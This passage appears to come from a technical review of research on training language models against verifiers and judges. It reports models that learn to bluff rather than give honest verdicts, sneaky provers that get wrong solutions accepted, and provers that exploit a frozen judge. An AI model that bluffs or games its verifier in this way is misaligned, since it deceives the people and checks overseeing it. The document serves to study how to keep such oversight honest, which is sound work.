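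They trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Let $h$ be the probability that the model gives the honest verdict on some buggy program. With $n$ answers per group, the average push toward honesty is

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(pr-b).$$

This is the replicator equation for two competing strategies, apart from a constant. Honesty grows if $pr/b>1$.

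Most of the runs used a logic puzzle instead of code. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to output a verdict on whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. The roles were the same as in the code runs, with one verdict rewarded without proof and one rewarded only with a valid certificate.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared two ways of rewarding honest verdicts that had the same average payoff at the start of training. The checker rewarded a certificate only if it was valid, as 77% of the model's certificates were at the start. The lottery gave every honest verdict a 77% chance of being rewarded, whether or not its certificate was valid. If $r$ is 1.234 times $b$, then $pr/b$ starts at 0.95, so an honest attempt initially earns on average 5% less than a bluff.

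In all four runs with the checker, the share of honest verdicts first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four runs with the lottery ended in bluffing. The checker rewarded the model for producing better certificates, and the share of valid ones rose to about 87%. That raised $pr/b$ to about 1.07, so honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing while the model still tried it often enough to learn. The lottery did not reward better certificates, so bluffing always earned more.

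The table shows how runs with the checker and the lottery ended at other starting values. A run counts as surviving if at least 60% of its final verdicts were honest in cases where a bluff was possible.

| Starting value of $pr/b$ | Puzzle | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Harder | 3 runs ended 20–47% honest | 3 runs ended at most 0.2% honest |
| 0.93 | Easier | 1 of 2 runs survived | The only run collapsed |
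| 0.95 | Easier | 4 of 4 runs survived | 4 of 4 runs collapsed |
| 1.07 | Easier | 2 of 2 runs survived | The only run survived |

The simple comparison of $pr$ with $b$ leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, training teaches the model to say "correct", and this habit carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for when a training step makes the model more honest:

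$$\tilde p\,r \;>\; b+s\,c\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

$\tilde p$ is the success rate on buggy programs, with most weight on those where the model still gives sometimes one verdict and sometimes the other. $W_t$ measures the total amount of this variation on buggy programs, and $W_o$ measures it on correct ones. On a correct program, the reward for the right verdict is $c$ higher than for the wrong one. The factor $s$ measures how strongly training on one kind of program changes the verdict on the other.

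Suppose $s=1$ and $c=b$. While the model is equally uncertain about both kinds of program, an honest attempt must earn more than twice the reward of a bluff for honesty to increase. Once the model has nearly settled on the correct programs, $W_o$ might be only a tenth of $W_t$, and an honest attempt needs only 10% more reward than a bluff. Runs that start slightly above $pr/b=1$ should therefore become less honest at first and then recover. On the easier puzzle, runs that started at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94% before climbing back to at least 94%.

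The carry-over also works in the opposite direction, so rewarding bug reports too heavily can make models reject correct programs. At $pr/b=3$, two small code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after training, down from 80% and 74%.

These experiments also give some evidence that the starting point matters. On the harder puzzle, the original model started with a 66% success rate, and a version already trained with a reward only for valid certificates started at 77%. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained both at $r/b=1.39$, which made $pr/b$ 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. The improved model ended between 78% and 82% honest, and the original between 20% and 47%. Since the original was slowly recovering, longer training might have narrowed the gap.

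Collapsed models still represented the truth internally. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before this training, and afterward it could still distinguish the cases that the model answered identically. The model had learned to bluff rather than just forgetting how to solve the puzzle.

The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the reported thresholds rest on one or two runs. The exact threshold also depends on the algorithm, and these runs omitted the step in standard GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The checker was a fixed program, so the runs do not show how a judge that learns would respond to bluffs.

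### Verifiers that learn

In the prover-verifier experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier did learn. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was much smaller than the prover. In each round, the researchers retrained the verifier from its original weights on solutions by the original prover and by the provers from earlier rounds. They then retrained the prover in its helpful role and in its sneaky role, where the aim is to get wrong solutions accepted.

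In the runs analyzed most closely, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones, so the verifier did not defeat the sneaky prover. But the sneaky prover needed more training steps from round to round to reach that point. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

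Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that fits their equilibrium theorem better than the one in their main runs. Training went worse with it, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps in later rounds. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the math. The theorem describes what happens at equilibrium, and here it was a poor guide to which reward would train well.

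A prover that had no assigned role and was rewarded only for high scores learned to exploit the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round of this version when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This drop generally took longer in later rounds.

Their main method produced a helpful prover that reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). However, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, while the other model's solutions became harder to follow.

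Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by splitting the prover's job in two. They trained a solver to get the right answer, then froze it. They trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work, without changing the answer, so that the verifier could check it. A sneaky version of the translator, which knew the true answer, wrote convincing arguments for a different one. The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B.

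The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver and only 22.3% in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. The ordinary game's lower accuracy may be partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. As in the runs of Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky player needed more steps in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the runs don't establish how much legibility the translator added.

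Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier question the prover over several turns. GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers discussed whether a program met its specification. Both learned through eight rounds of expert iteration, which fine-tunes models on their own successful attempts. The two protocols with the largest gains improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. One used a single prover, and the other used two provers that could not talk to each other.

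Both in debate and when trained alone, the verifier rejected too many programs at first and drifted further toward rejection. The drift came from the fine-tuning data, which included only the conversations in which the verifier was right, even though half of the programs had a bug. If the verifier accepts 40% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones, acceptances make up only 31% of its correct decisions, so it learns to reject most programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the true label early in training, the drift became much weaker.

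Hammond and Adam-Day also trained small networks that began with no language. The task was to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. When the verifier could question one prover, it learned to solve the task almost perfectly. In three other protocols, including debate, the provers gave it no measurable help. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, which has a simple solution if the verifier can question one prover. This result therefore doesn't show that the other protocols generally lead to uninformative play.

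### Checking the predictions

The best-supported prediction is that models trained against a frozen judge will learn to exploit its weaknesses. The generator and the critic did so in the runs of Kenton and colleagues, as did the critic in the concurrent debate experiment. The prover did so within each round when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded it only for high scores. But this prediction follows from ordinary optimization, so it would hold even if the results about signaling games were wrong.

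The prediction that strict honest equilibria last has some indirect support. Accuracy stayed near its peak in the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, and the improved model of Bottman and Oblomkov was at least 67% honest at every evaluation after they lowered the payoff for honesty. But neither team showed that its models had reached a strict equilibrium. A direct test would be to slightly disturb a trained prover and a learning judge, then check whether further training returns both to their earlier behavior.

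The critics' arguments mixed real errors with spurious ones, which fits the prediction of partial honesty. This is weak evidence for a hybrid equilibrium, because critics would also mix the two if a frozen judge couldn't tell them apart. No one has checked whether a judge trusts a language model's arguments just often enough to make the model indifferent about making false ones. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles, but their judge could not lose trust in the critic, which is what keeps cycles going. In the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, the prover and verifier gained alternately because of the training schedule.

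None of these experiments varied the share of true claims, so it remains unknown whether a learning judge will ignore arguments when most claims are true. Kirchner and colleagues used balanced data, as did Hammond and Adam-Day, whose judge still drifted toward rejection. Balanced data may therefore not be enough to prevent a one-sided judge.

No one has tested whether a judge learns to follow arguments on some topics and ignore them on others. Hammond and Adam-Day found some programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts, but it may have been wrong only because those programs were hard. A better test would compare the verifier's accuracy across topics and check whether its verdict changes when the prover's argument changes.

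The prediction that a good default verdict can make ignoring the arguments risk-dominant is also untested. In Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention experiments, the model answering the question could abstain, but the judge could not. A test would have to let a learning judge abstain, vary the reward for abstaining, and start some runs with informative arguments and others without them.
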